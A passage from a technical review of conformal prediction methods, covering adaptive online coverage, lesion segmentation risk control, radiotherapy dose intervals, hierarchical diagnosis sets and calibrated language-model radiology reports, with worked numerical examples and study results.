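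*Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) states the bound in terms of the starting and final levels, which allows a tighter upper limit on the number of misses. Since the final level is at least −0.05, the number of misses can exceed 100 by at most (0.1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 3. The margin of 19 applies only to having too few misses.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of stock prices, with a coverage target of 90% and a step size of 0.005. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years. The fixed-level method's coverage drifted far from the target, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range that independent misses at a rate of 10% would produce. They present four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed-level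 method clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI did well on all 12. A two-year average can't show whether the misses were concentrated in the worst weeks of the crisis.

### What the long-run rate leaves open

The bound limits the number of misses but not the width of the intervals. A rule that returns every possible value for nine hours and an empty set in the tenth has exactly 90% coverage without using any information about the patient. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) objects to long-run coverage as a criterion for this reason.

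ACI can show some of this behaviour. Three misses in a row lower the working level from 0.1 to −0.035, which makes the next seven intervals infinite. With hourly forecasts, the nurse gets no information for seven hours, just after the patient's condition has changed.

Misses can also cluster. Suppose a patient settles overnight and the forecasts, one every few minutes, keep improving, so 80 intervals in a row contain the true value. The working level climbs to 0.5, and the interval is now set to cover only half of the recent scores. If the patient then deteriorates so fast that each error is larger than the last, the next 12 intervals all miss before the level falls below zero. The 92 steps contain 12 misses, fewer than three above the expected 9.2, so the sequence satisfies the bound even though every miss occurred during the deterioration. A hospital stay may also be too short for a long-run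 average to be informative. Over 72 hourly forecasts, the bound allows anything from no misses to ten.

A smaller step makes the level more stable but slower to react. At γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.181 after 1,000 steps and takes about 9,500 steps to fall to 0.019. Because the level moves after every outcome, a larger step makes the probability of a miss vary more, even when the data do not change. If the scores are independent and their distribution is known, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of this probability at about 5 percentage points for γ = 0.05 and 1.5 points for γ = 0.005. The thresholds then vary about as much as those from ordinary calibration sets of 40 and 400 cases, respectively.

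Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this instability is unavoidable. They compare a method with an ideal predictor, which knows the distribution and misses with probability exactly α at every step, by counting the steps at which only one of the two covers the outcome. Over 10,000 steps at α = 0.1, the ideal predictor misses about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must always stay within 19 of the expected number of misses therefore has to depart from the ideal predictor repeatedly.

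In the general version, the number of misses may differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β), where κ is a constant and a larger β makes the limit tighter. When the data are independent and come from one distribution, the least possible disagreement with the ideal predictor grows in proportion to √T if β is at most 1/2, and to T^β if β is larger. Split conformal prediction also achieves the √T rate, but without a long-run limit on misses, so adding a limit with β at most 1/2 does not worsen the rate. ACI with shrinking steps can meet the same limits, but its disagreement grows in proportion to T^((1+β)/2). At β = 1/2 and 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, the least possible disagreement is 100 and ACI's is 1,000.

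The method gets its better rate by sometimes overriding split conformal prediction, which it runs on all past scores. It returns every possible value when a miss would break the upper limit, and an empty set when a hit would break the lower one. Deliberately missing an outcome to meet a quota makes no clinical sense, but a hospital can limit only excess misses and keep the same rate, because the rate depends on the looser of the two limits. However, split conformal prediction on all past scores reacts slowly to drift, and Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the data change.

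Some users can't tolerate even a temporary excess of misses. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, gives the example of an inspection line that can afford one correction for every ten parts and cannot borrow from later parts. The number of misses must then never exceed αt at any time t, so at α = 0.1 the first nine sets have to include everything. Liu proves that this constraint makes the sets larger even when the user knows the distribution exactly. For independent data and under regularity conditions, the total extra size after T predictions is of order

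- log T, if the user judges it at one date fixed in advance;
- T^(1/3), if the expected total must stay low at every date;
- √T, if the user looks back and picks the worst date.

All three grow more slowly than T, so the extra size per prediction shrinks over time. Most of the extra size comes early, so a short deployment would have more of it per prediction.

Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, cite a proof by Srinivas that no useful guarantee of short intervals holds for every data sequence without further assumptions. Their strategy treats forecasting as a repeated game against the data. It maintains long-run coverage on any sequence, and its guarantee on interval length is stronger when the data are more regular.

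### Repairs to the basic rule

Some fixes to ACI change how the step size is chosen. Gibbs and Candès' theory suggests a step proportional to the square root of how much the ideal level changes from one time to the next, which nobody knows in advance. Two later methods, AgACI and DtACI, avoid having to pick one step by running several copies of ACI with different steps and combining them according to how well each has done. Another option is to shrink the step over time, which lets the threshold settle if the data are stable but slows the response to a late change.

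Some methods update the threshold instead of the level. With a step of 2 mmHg, a miss widens the interval by 1.8 mmHg on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.2. Three misses in a row then widen it by 5.4 mmHg on each side instead of making it infinite. The long-run guarantee still holds if the scores have a known upper limit. Conformal PID control, named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in engineering, adds two terms to this update. One corrects for an accumulated excess or shortage of misses, and the other forecasts the next score quantile. The forecast can widen the intervals before a period of predictably larger errors, such as the weekly peak in admissions, whereas ACI widens them only after misses occur.

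Strongly adaptive methods are designed to recover quickly after a sudden change. They limit the excess quantile loss, the penalty that quantile regression minimises, over every stretch of time instead of only over the whole series. Gui and colleagues point out that a low excess loss does not by itself guarantee coverage. Liang and colleagues instead monitor the scores for drift and update the calibration set when they detect a change. Their method keeps the probability of coverage at each step close to the target, at nearly the best possible rate, even when the timing and form of the shift are unknown. But the theory assumes that the data points are independent, and readings from one patient are not.

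Residual-based methods use the dependence between errors. EnbPI trains an ensemble of models on resampled data, computes the errors of past predictions, and replaces old errors with new ones as outcomes arrive. SPCI predicts the quantiles of the next error from recent errors. If the last five forecasts were each about 5 mmHg too low, it can shift the interval upward, while a method that uses only absolute errors would widen it in both directions. These methods can give narrower intervals when the errors follow a pattern, but unlike ACI's, their coverage guarantees require assumptions about the dependence.

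Dependence between readings can also bias the errors themselves. The leave-one-out jackknife removes one reading, trains the model on the rest and records the error on the removed reading. A model trained on the blood pressure at 10:00 and 12:00 can easily estimate it at 11:00, so the recorded errors are smaller than those of real forecasts. Gui and colleagues report that Jiang and co-authors found severe undercoverage in this situation in 2026, even when the dependence was short-lived. "Leave a window out" proposes also removing a block of neighbouring readings before training. Coverage is then approximately right if the fitting method is stable and the dependence is limited.

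ACI also gives similar widths to easy and hard cases at the same moment. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (Lai and Raskutti, 2026) gives more weight to past scores from inputs similar to the current one, so a patient in shock gets an interval based mainly on other unstable periods. Because its intervals are always finite, the method cannot compensate for repeated misses at its widest setting, and it guarantees long-run coverage only if such episodes are rare. Zhu and colleagues learn the weights with an attention mechanism that compares the internal features of a neural network. They report intervals up to 88% narrower than standard online conformal prediction at the target coverage, though the typical reduction is smaller.

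Another way to steady the intervals is to add a signal from the ordinary conformal threshold, which changes slowly. Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*, tested this on three synthetic and five real datasets and reported narrower intervals in most cases, with coverage near the target. But their worst-case bound on the long-run miss rate includes an error term that does not shrink with time. They consider this error small in practice, but a hospital that chose online conformal prediction for its assumption-free guarantee would lose part of that guarantee.

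### Forecasts for several hours ahead

A monitor may forecast each of the next six hours at once. The simplest extension of ACI to this case, which Szabadváry proposed in 2024, keeps a separate level for each horizon. The six-hour forecast is usually the least accurate, so it gets wider intervals.

With 90% coverage at each of six horizons, as many as 60% of paths can leave the band at some point if the misses at different horizons never coincide. Setting α to 0.1/6, or about 1.7%, at each horizon keeps the long-run share of such paths near 10% or below, but the intervals are wider than necessary when misses tend to occur together. A recent method, O²CP, reduces this excess width by estimating how errors at different horizons are related and choosing the intervals jointly.

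Errors from overlapping forecasts are also correlated. If one forecast is issued at 10:00 for 16:00 and another at 11:00 for 17:00, unforeseen events in the five hours between 11:00 and 16:00 can affect both errors. For optimal forecasts h steps ahead, Wang and Hyndman (2026) show that the errors approximately follow a moving-average process of order h−1, in which errors fewer than h steps apart are correlated. Their method uses earlier errors to predict part of the coming error and adjusts the interval accordingly.

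### Conformal prediction in a controller

A controller acts on each forecast immediately and observes the result at the next step. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses ACI to decide when a backup controller should take over from one that pursues a task without regard to safety. A neural network estimates how safe each proposed action is, and an ordinary safety filter switches to the backup when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold. The paper's method, ACoFi, adds a margin to the threshold, equal to a quantile of how much the network has overestimated safety so far. ACI adjusts the quantile level after every step.

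The first experiment simulated a car that steers around two obstacles to reach a goal. It used α = 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, and ran each controller 16 times, for about 600 steps per run. Three of the four conditions disturbed the speed, the steering or both in ways that were absent from the network's training data.

| Condition | Unsafe steps, task controller alone | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
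|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in every condition, but it also used the backup more, so a stricter fixed threshold might have done as well. The second simulation gives better evidence that adapting the threshold helps. In it, a car with more complex dynamics had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could, with 25 runs for each setting. At α = 0.4, ACoFi used the backup for 416 steps and had 44 unsafe steps, while the fixed threshold used it for 435 and had 140. ACoFi also reached slightly more goals, 1.32 per run against 1.16. Both filters reached far fewer goals than the task controller alone, which reached 5.92.

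The same neural network runs the filter and labels steps as unsafe, so the counts do not measure collisions and would miss any danger that the network cannot detect. The guarantee has the same limitation because it applies to the network's safety value, which in the long run falls below the predicted lower limit on at most a share α of steps. At α = 0.2, that would allow about 120 steps in a run of 600, so the guarantee alone does not explain why unsafe steps were so rare.

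### Waiting for outcomes

In medicine, the outcome often arrives long after the prediction, and this delay is the main practical limit on online correction. Suppose a hospital discharges 20 patients a day and predicts at discharge what each patient's kidney function will be 30 days later. If the intervals start to miss today, the first evidence arrives in 30 days, after the hospital has issued another 600 predictions, and no choice of step size can correct those intervals in time.

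ACI can run with delayed outcomes if each outcome updates the level that its own prediction used. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of τ steps splits the method into τ separate sequences. With a delay of five steps, the sixth prediction uses the level updated from the first, the eleventh uses the level updated from the sixth, and the second prediction starts another sequence. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the same approach for a related algorithm, with one copy for each step of the longest delay.

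Each sequence satisfies the ordinary bound, but excess misses can add up across sequences. With hourly forecasts for 24 hours ahead, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each of the 24 sequences can have up to three excess misses, so the limit over 1,000 steps is 172 misses instead of 103. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), which treats many series observed together, constants in the guarantees likewise grow in proportion to the maximum delay.

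Whether a delay matters depends on how long errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt propose dividing the delay by the time over which the dependence between errors fades. If the correlation between errors falls by 10% with each hour that separates them, this time is about 9.5 hours. A one-hour delay then gives a ratio of 0.1, and the last error is still a good guide to the next one. A 24-hour delay gives a ratio of 2.5, and the correlation has dropped to 0.08, so correcting for the previous day's error mostly adds noise. In their simulations, the ratio explained performance well when the errors were correlated over time. It was less informative when only the size of the errors persisted, or when the series switched between hidden states. It does not apply to an abrupt, permanent change, which has no typical fading time.

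Some outcomes never arrive, or the hospital can't follow every patient long enough to learn them. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* discards outcomes that arrive after a fixed deadline. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assumes that the user can track only a limited number of pending predictions, and chooses which to track and for how long so that the long-run risk approaches its target. The choice matters because patients with known outcomes may differ from the rest. If a hospital learns kidney function only for patients who return to its own clinic, ACI will correct the intervals for those patients, but coverage could remain poor for patients too ill to return.

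## Segmentations, dose maps and hierarchical labels

A band around 24 hourly forecasts has 24 parts that can be right or wrong, while a tumour outline has one for every pixel, so there are too many possible outlines to list. Even if only 100 pixels along the edge are uncertain, they allow 2^100 outlines, or about 10^30.

The hospital can make the output usable in three ways. It can show a single outline and limit a loss, such as the share of the tumour that the outline misses. It can give each part of the output its own margin or interval and calibrate these so that all or most of them are right at once. Or it can show a short description that covers many outputs, such as "pneumonia" for several more specific diagnoses.

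### Limiting the missed share of a lesion

A segmentation model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the lesion, and the usual mask contains the pixels with a probability of at least 0.5. Lowering this cut-off can only add pixels, so the share of the lesion that the mask misses cannot rise. Conformal risk control therefore applies, with each scan's missed share as the loss. With 199 calibration scans and a limit of 10%, the hospital uses the highest cut-off at which the mean missed share on those scans is at most about 9.5%. The remaining half a percentage point allows for the new scan. The limit applies only to scans that contain a lesion, since the missed share has no meaning for the others.

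In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested the method on 1,781 colonoscopy images of polyps, which are growths in the bowel. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a 10% limit on the missed share. Over 1,000 random splits, the missed share on the remaining images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average is close to the limit because, under mild conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), here 9.8%. With an average this close to the limit, nearly half of the splits probably had a missed share above 10%.

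A limit on missed pixels does not restrict how much healthy tissue the mask includes, but training can reduce that amount. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned a polyp model with the risk limit built into the training objective, which lowered the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit.

A hospital might prefer to limit the share of marked pixels that are healthy. That share can rise or fall as the mask grows, so the ordinary rule loses its guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss for which the rule fails almost completely. Their remedy replaces each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which works well only if the loss is nearly monotone. The failure may be mild in practice. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) found that the ordinary rule and a corrected version gave almost identical results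 with 500 calibration images of polyps.

### When a few lesions are missed badly

With 199 scans, the rule requires the missed shares to add up to at most 19. A cut-off that captures 180 lesions completely and misses the other 19 entirely would pass. The table compares this limit with two alternatives.

| Limit | Requirement on the 199 calibration scans | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| The missed share averages at most 10% | Missed shares add up to at most 19 | One lesion in ten missed entirely |
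| 95% confidence that the average is at most 10% | At most 12 misses, if the model either finds or misses each lesion entirely | One lesion in ten missed entirely |
| At most 10% of the lesion missed in 90% of scans | At most 19 scans with more than 10% missed | Any loss in the other 10% of scans |

The high-confidence limit protects the hospital against an unlucky calibration set, but it still limits only an average. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images*, use the per-scan limit in the last row. For each calibration scan, they find the highest cut-off at which the mask misses no more than a tolerated share of the lesion. They then apply the usual conformal quantile to these cut-offs. With 199 scans and α = 0.1, the hospital would rank the cut-offs from highest to lowest and take the 180th.

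Tan and colleagues tested this on six collections of three-dimensional scans with five models, allowing one scan in five to exceed the tolerance. With the standard cut-off of 0.5, between 30% and 63% of scans were within the tolerance, depending on the model and collection. Calibration raised this to between 79% and 83%, against a target of 80%. On kidney tumours, where the standard cut-off missed about half of the lesion on average, calibration with a tolerance of 10% reduced the average missed share to between 5% and 6%. The guarantee applies to the next scan, and its probability also covers the draw of the calibration set. It therefore differs from a high-confidence limit on the average, although Tan and colleagues present the two as equivalent.

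*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* addresses the same unevenness by adapting the method to each image. In its examples, the missed share varies less between images than it does with ordinary risk control.

Even a per-scan limit on missed voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) can hide a missed lesion when a scan contains several. If a patient has one tumour of 9,500 voxels and another of 500, missing the small one counts as a loss of only 5%. The hospital could count missed lesions instead, but lowering the cut-off may not be enough to find them. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) cites a study of PET/CT scans in which one cut-off could meet a limit on missed tumour voxels but not on missed lesions, because the network had given some lesions no support and no useful cut-off could recover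 them.

Mossina and Friedrich (2025) proposed another method, which grows the model's mask outwards. For each calibration scan, the user counts how many one-pixel layers the mask needs before it contains the true lesion. The conformal threshold of these counts becomes the margin for new scans. A surgeon can easily interpret a margin of six pixels. However, if the model misses a second lesion 40 pixels away, the mask needs at least 40 layers to reach it. Growing the mask also cannot remove healthy tissue that the model marked by mistake, as *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) points out. That paper's method adjusts the probabilities before calibration and could remove small areas of such tissue.

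### Errors far from the outline

Clinicians increasingly review a model's mask instead of drawing their own. Paul and colleagues leave the mask unchanged and flag the pixels where it is likely to be wrong. A second network estimates the risk of an error at each pixel. Conformal risk control then determines how many pixels to flag so that, on average, at most a chosen share of the errors goes unflagged.

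A single limit on the share of errors missed across the whole image can be misleading. Suppose a mask has 1,000 wrong pixels, 900 in a thin band along its outline and 100 in a part of the lesion that the model failed to segment. Flagging only the 900 misses just 10% of the errors, but a reviewer who follows the outline would probably have noticed the 900 anyway.

Paul and colleagues therefore calibrated the band around the outline and the rest of the image separately. On skin images and breast ultrasound images, a single limit met its overall target but missed 32% and 36% of the errors away from the outline. Separate limits reduced these figures to 19% and 21%, but increased the average flagged area by 1.6 percentage points for skin and 4.9 for ultrasound. In the most heavily flagged 5% of ultrasound images, a reviewer would have to check more than 38% of the image. The ultrasound data do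 not identify patients, so the researchers had to assume that the images were independent.

### Scans from another hospital

Random splits of one collection cannot show whether a cut-off still works elsewhere. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) calibrated a separate cut-off for each of 12 abdominal organs on AMOS, a research collection. They wanted 90% confidence that the model would miss at most 10% of an organ's voxels on average. They then applied the cut-offs unchanged to 163 patients from RAOS, a clinical collection in which many patients had had surgery.

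The limits held on AMOS, but seven of the 12 organs exceeded 10% on RAOS. The last column of the table shows how many labelled RAOS cases were enough to restore the limit while at least half of the marked voxels belonged to the organ.

| Organ | Missed share, AMOS | Missed share, RAOS | Local cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 6.3% | 8.5% | 25 |
| Stomach | 6.1% | 8.5% | 25 |
| Right kidney | 6.4% | 14.3% | 25 |
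| Pancreas | 6.3% | 15.2% | about 40 |
| Oesophagus | 6.4% | 15.2% | about 80 |
| Duodenum | 6.3% | 29.7% | more than 100, if any |
| Adrenal glands | 0% | 0% | more than 100, if any |

The adrenal glands have a perfect score only because calibration set their cut-off to zero, which marks the entire scan as adrenal gland. The missed share therefore has to be read alongside the amount of healthy tissue marked. A small calibration set can hide problems in the same way. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on 59 AMOS cases instead of the full set, typically only two organs exceeded the limit on RAOS, because the smaller set required more cautious cut-offs, which marked more tissue.

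The researchers could not identify the cause of the failures. Missed shares were nearly the same for patients with and without organ removal, and the data lacked details of scanners and protocols. They decided against covariate weighting because they could not assume that scans and organ outlines were related in the same way in both collections.

The numbers of local cases come from a confidence bound that tightens when losses vary little between patients. A more common bound needed 30 to 40 cases instead of 25 for the six easiest organs. Conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15, but it limits the average loss over calibration sets and left more patients with badly missed organs. With 25 local cases, it missed more than 10% of an organ in up to 17% of scans, compared with at most 1% for the tighter high-confidence bound. In the worst scans, conformal risk control missed the organ entirely.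 The comparison somewhat favors the high-confidence bound, because its figures cover only the six easiest organs, while those for conformal risk control cover nine.

The remaining evidence on transfer is thinner. When Paul and colleagues applied their flagging thresholds to an external set of skin images, the missed errors exceeded the limits both near the outline and away from it. Recalibrating on 100 local images brought the averages back below the limits. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) applied weighted conformal prediction to synthetic CT scans and states that the method still needs testing on real scans from several centres. One of its test groups had 73 patients, few enough that an observed coverage of 90% is compatible with a true coverage between about 81% and 96%.

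### Dose intervals for a whole patient

Radiotherapy planners can use a model based on earlier treatment plans to predict the dose each voxel of a patient's body will receive. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, added intervals to such predictions for head-and-neck cancer. They could not pool the errors of all voxels as if they were exchangeable, because only patients are. Calibrating each voxel position separately would be valid but of little use, since the same position may lie inside one patient's head and outside another's body.

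They instead reduce each patient's errors to one score, either the maximum or a quantile. The maximum score is the largest error at any voxel. Like the band for 24 hourly forecasts, its intervals contain the true dose at every voxel of a new patient with probability at least 1−α. The quantile score is the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors. Its intervals contain the true dose in at least 90% of a new patient's voxels, again with probability at least 1−α.

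Suppose a patient has ten voxels with errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 35 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed dose. The maximum score is 35 and the quantile score is 8. A single voxel at the edge of the treatment beam, where the dose changes steeply, can have an error of 35 and so widen the intervals everywhere.

Brodeur and colleagues calibrated on 50 patients and tested on another 50, repeating this for 25 random splits. They set α = 0.1, so the threshold was the 46th smallest calibration score. Both scores reached their targets, but their interval widths were very different. The table gives typical widths in gray (Gy). The highest prescribed dose was 70 Gy, and they cut off all intervals at 0 and 80 Gy.

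| Score | Thresholds | Organs at risk | Target volumes | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | One for the whole body | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Maximum | One per region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| Quantile | One for the whole body | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Quantile | One per region | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| Quantile, scaled | One per region | 14.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

An interval 56 Gy wide for an organ at risk is useless for planning. The quantile score gives narrower intervals because it permits errors in a tenth of the voxels, but with one threshold for the whole body, all of those voxels could lie in the spinal cord. Separate thresholds for each region prevent this if the regions are small enough, but the study grouped all organs at risk together. Grouping by region does not split the calibration set as grouping by patient does, because every patient contributes a score to each region.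 However, with three guarantees of 90%, the chance that at least one region fails can be as high as 30%.

The method in the last row divides each error by the disagreement among 16 copies of the model, so the intervals are wider where the copies disagree. The same scaling widened the maximum intervals in most regions. One voxel where the copies agree on a wrong dose is enough to produce an extreme score.

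The more basic difficulty is that a patient can have several acceptable plans. A planner may spare the left salivary gland at the expense of the right, or the reverse. Intervals that cover both plans include low and high doses at each gland, so they also cover a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which may not be acceptable. Brodeur and colleagues therefore interpret the widths as uncertainty about reproducing the reference plan, not about whether a different plan would be acceptable. They suggest that future work should target clinically important properties of the whole dose distribution. Ordinary split conformal prediction would already be enough for a single number per patient, such as the average dose to one gland.

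### Several findings at once

The label of a chest X-ray with several findings also has many parts, though far fewer than an image. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) treats 11 catheter conditions as separate yes-or-no questions and calibrates each at 90% coverage. Coverage of the whole report can be much lower. If misses were independent, all 11 answers would be covered for only 31% of patients.

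The maximum score also solves this problem. The hospital scores each condition as one minus the probability of its true status, and takes the highest of the 11 scores for each calibration patient. If the threshold is 0.7, a status stays possible when its probability is at least 0.3. The report lists each condition as present, absent or, if its probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, uncertain. A list with three uncertain conditions represents eight possible combinations. For at least 90% of patients, the list includes the true status of all 11 conditions.

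When a partly correct list is still useful, the hospital can limit the omitted share instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs of 80 kinds of object. They calibrated on 4,000 images with a limit of 10%, and the omitted share averaged 9.96%.

### Labels in a hierarchy

A prediction set with seven lung diseases is easier to read if a few broader terms can replace some of them. Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024), in *Conformal Structured Prediction*, build such sets from a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from broader labels to narrower ones and never form a loop. A narrow label can have more than one broader label above it. The user chooses m, the maximum number of labels in a set. For a given value τ, the method finds the set of at most m labels that covers the fewest diagnoses with a total probability of at least τ. It does this with an integer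 program, a standard kind of optimisation over yes-or-no choices.

Here is a small hierarchy with invented probabilities for one patient.

| Broad label | Narrower label | Diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Pneumonia | Bacterial pneumonia | 0.40 |
| Infection | Pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | 0.24 |
| Infection | | Tuberculosis | 0.01 |
| Airway disease | | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 0.15 |
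| Airway disease | | Asthma | 0.01 |
| Cancer | | Primary lung cancer | 0.10 |
| Cancer | | Metastasis | 0.09 |

"Lung disease" stands above all of these. The next table shows the chosen sets, with the number of diagnoses they cover.

| τ | At most one label | At most two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | pneumonia (2) | pneumonia (2) |
| 0.75 | lung disease (7) | pneumonia, COPD (3) |
| 0.82 | lung disease (7) | pneumonia, cancer (4) |
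| 0.95 | lung disease (7) | lung disease (7) |

Allowing a third label would reduce the last set to pneumonia, COPD and cancer, which cover five diagnoses. With two labels, raising τ from 0.75 to 0.82 removes COPD from the set, even though a higher τ is meant to be more cautious. Ordinary conformal prediction requires sets that only grow as τ rises, so Zhang and colleagues choose τ with the fixed-order version of learn then test. They try values from the highest down and use the last one before the sets miss too many true diagnoses among the calibration patients. With 100 patients, the limit for 95% confidence in 90% coverage is again four misses. Whether or not the sets grow with τ, the procedure can return a value with coverage below 90% only if the first such value it tries passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

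The paper also gives a rule for marginal coverage, but the rule appears slightly too lenient. It allows (n+1)α misses, or ten among 100 patients, where split conformal prediction allows nine. Even for sets that do grow with τ, ten misses can lower average coverage to 89.1%, so the high-confidence version is safer.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on five tasks: handwritten numbers, photographs, questions whose answer is a year, computer programs and emotions in online comments. On the questions about years, average coverage was close to the target with the marginal rule and above it with the high-confidence rule. In almost every setting, the sets were smaller than those of an earlier method that forces sets to grow with τ. For a building completed in 1979, a standard prediction set contained six separate years. With at most four intervals, the new method gave 1979, 1997, 2007 and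 2015–2019; with one interval, it gave 1979–2019. None of the tasks was medical, and the integer program can be slow for large, dense hierarchies.

Angelopoulos and colleagues take a simpler approach to hierarchies. They start from the most probable diagnosis, move up to broader labels, and limit the expected number of steps between the chosen label and the nearest one that includes the true diagnosis. If the model answers "pneumonia" but the patient has tuberculosis, the loss is one step, because the next label up, "infection", includes tuberculosis. If the patient has COPD, the loss is two steps. This loss counts all steps equally, and Zhang and colleagues' method also counts all diagnoses equally when it looks for the smallest set. In medicine, a hierarchy that groups diseases by treatment may therefore be more useful than one based on anatomy, because a clinician can act on a broad label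 if all the diagnoses under it call for the same treatment.

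## Text written by language models

A hierarchy contains a fixed list of diagnoses, but a language model can write too many different radiology reports for the hospital to score every possible one when building a prediction set. The hospital also needs a person or a program to judge whether a report is acceptable, because two correct reports may share few words.

The hospital can return several reports, of which at least one should be acceptable. It can also delete doubtful claims from a single answer, or let the model decline to answer. Each option has a conformal guarantee, but the guarantee is about what the judge accepts. In a 2026 test on chest X-rays, a common automatic judge's verdicts showed no positive relation to those of radiologists.

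### Sampling until one report is acceptable

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, replaced the search through all possible texts with repeated sampling. For each new X-ray, the method

1. samples a report from the model;
2. discards it if the model gave it a low probability, or if it is too similar to a report already in the set;
3. stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples, and otherwise samples again.

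Suppose every sample had a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. Seven samples would then be enough for 90% coverage, because the chance that all seven fail is 0.7⁷, or 8%. In practice the chance is unknown and differs between patients, so the user applies learn then test to calibrate the cut-offs for probability, similarity and set confidence, counting a miss for each patient whose set contains no acceptable report. Sometimes no combination of cut-offs can pass the test. For example, 90% coverage is impossible if 15% of patients have no acceptable report among 20 samples.

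Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports generated by a model built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels, mostly findings, from a report, and counted a generated report as acceptable only if all 14 labels matched those of the radiologist's report. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate never exceeded the chosen limit. Because the same CheXbert test was used for both the calibration and the test reports, this confirms that the method works as the theory predicts, but not that a radiologist would accept the reports.

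In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger model, Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma. They generated ten reports for each of 293 patients, and two radiologists checked all the reports for 97 of these patients against the images. Too few reports matched on all of CheXbert's labels for calibration, so the researchers accepted partial matches. They calibrated on the other 196 patients using CheXbert's labels, then measured coverage using the radiologists' verdicts. They also tested SCOPE-Gen, a later method by Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach that aims to need fewer samples. The ranges in the table come from two ways of scoring a set.

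| Coverage target | Method | Reports returned, out of ten | Patients with at least one acceptable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Quach and colleagues' method | 9.6–9.9 | 75–76% |
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 4.7–5.0 | 67–68% |
| 55% | Quach and colleagues' method | 8.1–10.0 | 67–77% |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen | 2.0–2.2 | 53–54% |

The older method met its targets by returning nearly everything. SCOPE-Gen fell slightly short, but with 97 patients the difference is within chance. (Two of its developers are among the authors of the test.)

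The table also shows that even when the method returned all ten reports for every patient, only 77% of patients had an acceptable one, and no calibration can raise that share. The radiologists accepted 39% of individual reports, so if reports for the same patient failed independently, more than 99% of patients would have had at least one acceptable report. MedGemma evidently tends to fail repeatedly on the same patients, so sampling more reports would probably help little.

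Even with a valid set, the radiologist has to read about five reports and work out which one, if any, is right. Other methods instead take a batch of reports and pick those reliable enough to use, while limiting the expected share of bad reports among those picked.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer can be mostly right, so removing the doubtful parts may be better than rewriting it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, give each a confidence score and delete those below a calibrated threshold. The score could be how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question repeatedly.

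Here is an invented answer to a patient who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner.

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | 0.96 | yes |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller | 0.88 | yes |
| Black stools can be a sign of bleeding | 0.81 | yes |
| Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin after a meal | 0.62 | no |
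| Warfarin wears off within an hour | 0.35 | no |

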